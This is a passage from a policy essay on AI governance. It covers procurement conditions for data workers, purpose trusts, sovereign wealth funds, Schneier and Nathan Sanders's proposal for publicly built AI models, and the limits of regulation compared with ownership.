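Volkswagen caused that kind of harm even though workers' representatives hold half the seats on its supervisory board and the state of Lower Saxony has a fifth of the votes, enough to block major decisions. It sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated on emissions tests. American researchers who tested the cars on the road found the first signs, and US regulators exposed the cheating in 2015.

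### Government contracts and data workers

Governments buy a lot of AI, and they could refuse to buy from developers whose suppliers treat data workers badly. A contract could set a minimum wage for everyone who labels data for the model, require counselling for people who review violent material, and let inspectors visit the supplier. These conditions are much easier to define than carefulness about safety, and they can apply to suppliers abroad. Electronics Watch, which monitors factories for European public buyers, helped thousands of migrant workers at an electronics company in Thailand recover the fees they had paid to get their jobs.

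The size of the contract limits what the buyer can demand. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If one of these ran for two years and earned the developer a 30 per cent profit, it would bring in at most $30 million a year in profit. That is less than the $40 million a year it would take to pay 10,000 data workers an extra $2 an hour, so the developer would do better to give up the contract. It might accept the demand if many agencies, or several governments, made it.

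A president can also remove such conditions. Joe Biden ordered federal contractors in 2021 to pay at least $15 an hour, and Donald Trump revoked the order in March 2025. A law covering all large companies would be harder to undo and would not depend on what the government buys. But the EU passed a law in 2024 requiring large companies to look for labour abuses among their suppliers, then delayed and narrowed it before it took effect.

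### Trusts with a social purpose

A purpose trust holds shares to pursue a stated aim instead of making money for anyone. In 2022 the family that owned Patagonia, an outdoor clothing company, gave all its voting shares to a trust that protects the company's environmental purpose. Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* argues for such trusts over a large government stake, on the grounds that American democracy is probably not healthy enough to use a stake well. Different trusts could also pursue different aims.

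Denmark has many companies controlled by charitable foundations. Christa Børsting and Steen Thomsen found in 2017 that these companies paid their employees more and kept them longer than other Danish companies did. But founders who care about their staff may be more likely to set up a foundation, so foundation control may not explain all of the difference.

Congress could combine trusts with a tax like the one in Sanders's bill by giving the new shares to several trusts, perhaps one for public safety and another for data workers. A president would find it harder to dismiss their trustees than to dismiss federal commissioners, but the tax would face the same challenge in court as a seizure of property.

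A trust still needs people and money to run the company. OpenAI's non-profit board had full legal control in 2023 and still gave way to the staff. A trust also gives outsiders no right to inspect the company, so it could not replace a regulator.

### Why Schneier and Sanders prefer public models

In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, data scientist Nathan E. Sanders and security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) share Bernie Sanders's goals but fear that his fund would defeat them. They argue that a government that owned half of an AI company would want what the other shareholders want. If Nvidia grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the value of the public's stake would double too, and the fund's managers would promote chip sales as eagerly as any investor. The government might loosen regulation, let companies exploit workers and users, and encourage people to use AI where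 it is unsuitable. Sanders and Schneier think the AI billionaires are open to the fund because they expect to gain more from friendly policies than they would lose in shares.

As evidence, they write that Norway's sovereign wealth fund has not made the oil companies it partly owns any greener, and that the country's dependence on those companies has held back its climate policy. They add that American public pension funds put returns ahead of the public interest.

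The Norwegian example is weaker than it looks because most of Norway's oil income comes from a 78 per cent tax on oil profits and from oil fields that the state partly owns, not from the fund's shares in foreign companies. Taxation can therefore make a government dependent on an industry too, and Schneier and Nathan Sanders want to share AI's wealth through taxation. They mention a tax on data centres' energy use, which Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed.

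The US government already takes 21 cents of every dollar of taxable corporate profit. If it also owned half the company, as under Bernie Sanders's plan, it would have a claim on half of the remaining 79 cents, for a total of 60.5 cents. The 5 per cent stake OpenAI reportedly offered would raise the government's share only to about 25 cents. The argument that ownership gives the government a financial interest in putting profit before safety is therefore strong against Sanders's plan but weak against OpenAI's offer. Shares may still distract politicians more than taxes do, because a share price can fall within minutes of a safety decision.

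Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose that public bodies build and run their own models to influence how AI develops. Private developers would have to match these models to win customers. Schneier and Sanders cite Apertus as an early example, though they admit it cannot compete with the best private models.

In August, Schneier and Sanders argued that the government should take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandoned them. They wrote that models are very expensive to train and lose their value within months, while competitors give similar ones away, but that many people would miss the products if the companies collapsed. Under their proposal, a body like a national laboratory would take over the research, and local or regional public bodies would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities. The laboratory would aim to make AI useful instead of pursuing artificial general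 intelligence, and would limit training according to its cost and benefit to the public.

This is consistent with their position in June, when they objected to the government sharing the profits of companies that still pursued profit. Their August plan applies only if there are no profits to share. But a government laboratory can have other reasons to hurry, such as a bigger budget or a lead over China, and the plan relies on Congress to restrain it. The plan's conditions also seemed distant in late September, when, according to Basu, OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

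### What public AI could add

Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) argue in *An Alternative to Regulation* that governments would regulate AI better if they built some of it. Officials who train and run models gain practical experience they cannot get from writing rules. Researchers could also study a public model's inner workings, which private developers usually keep secret. A public laboratory might therefore train the inspectors that regulators lack. The Public AI Network (2024) hopes such a laboratory would also develop safety practices that private developers could copy or governments could make compulsory.

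However, a public AI model could not stop other developers from releasing theirs. Competition from it would push private developers to improve what customers notice, such as price and privacy, but few customers will pay to protect strangers. If the public laboratory tried to lead the field, it would also add another team to the race, which usually makes a disaster more likely in Armstrong and colleagues' model of AI development.

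Cost is another obstacle. Vincent and colleagues warn that a public model has to compete with private ones or risk irrelevance. Schneier and Sanders put the annual research budget that Congress manages at $200 billion. Anthropic has committed to pay roughly $800 billion for computing power, equal to about four years of that budget, though it will spread the spending over a longer period. A public laboratory could save money by adapting an existing open model and staying some months behind. Such a model might be enough to train inspectors, but it would not reveal dangers that appear first in the newest models.

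Supporters of public AI want everyone to have access to it and researchers to see how it works, but this openness could also help people misuse a powerful model. Vincent and colleagues accept that complete transparency is not always desirable.

### What only an owner can do

Supporters of ownership can reply that rules mostly forbid things. The Public AI Network similarly argues that regulation lets society press the brakes but not steer. A regulator can block a release, but it cannot easily make managers investigate an odd result that no rule covers, or move their best researchers from making models more powerful to making them safer. An owner with a board majority can do both, and can replace managers who refuse. A golden share or a passive stake does not give the government that power, and holding half the board seats may produce only deadlock.

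The reply is weaker for pay and working conditions. A court can check whether a data worker received $5 an hour, so a government can require that wage by law or contract. A government unwilling to do so is unlikely to be a generous employer if it buys shares in a developer.

Supporters can also point out that governments delay and repeal laws. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, and Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws. But Congress could repeal the law behind a public fund just as easily before the fund began paying every voter $1,000 a year. After that, few politicians would dare to abolish the fund, but they could keep the payments and remove the commissioners' duty to promote public safety.
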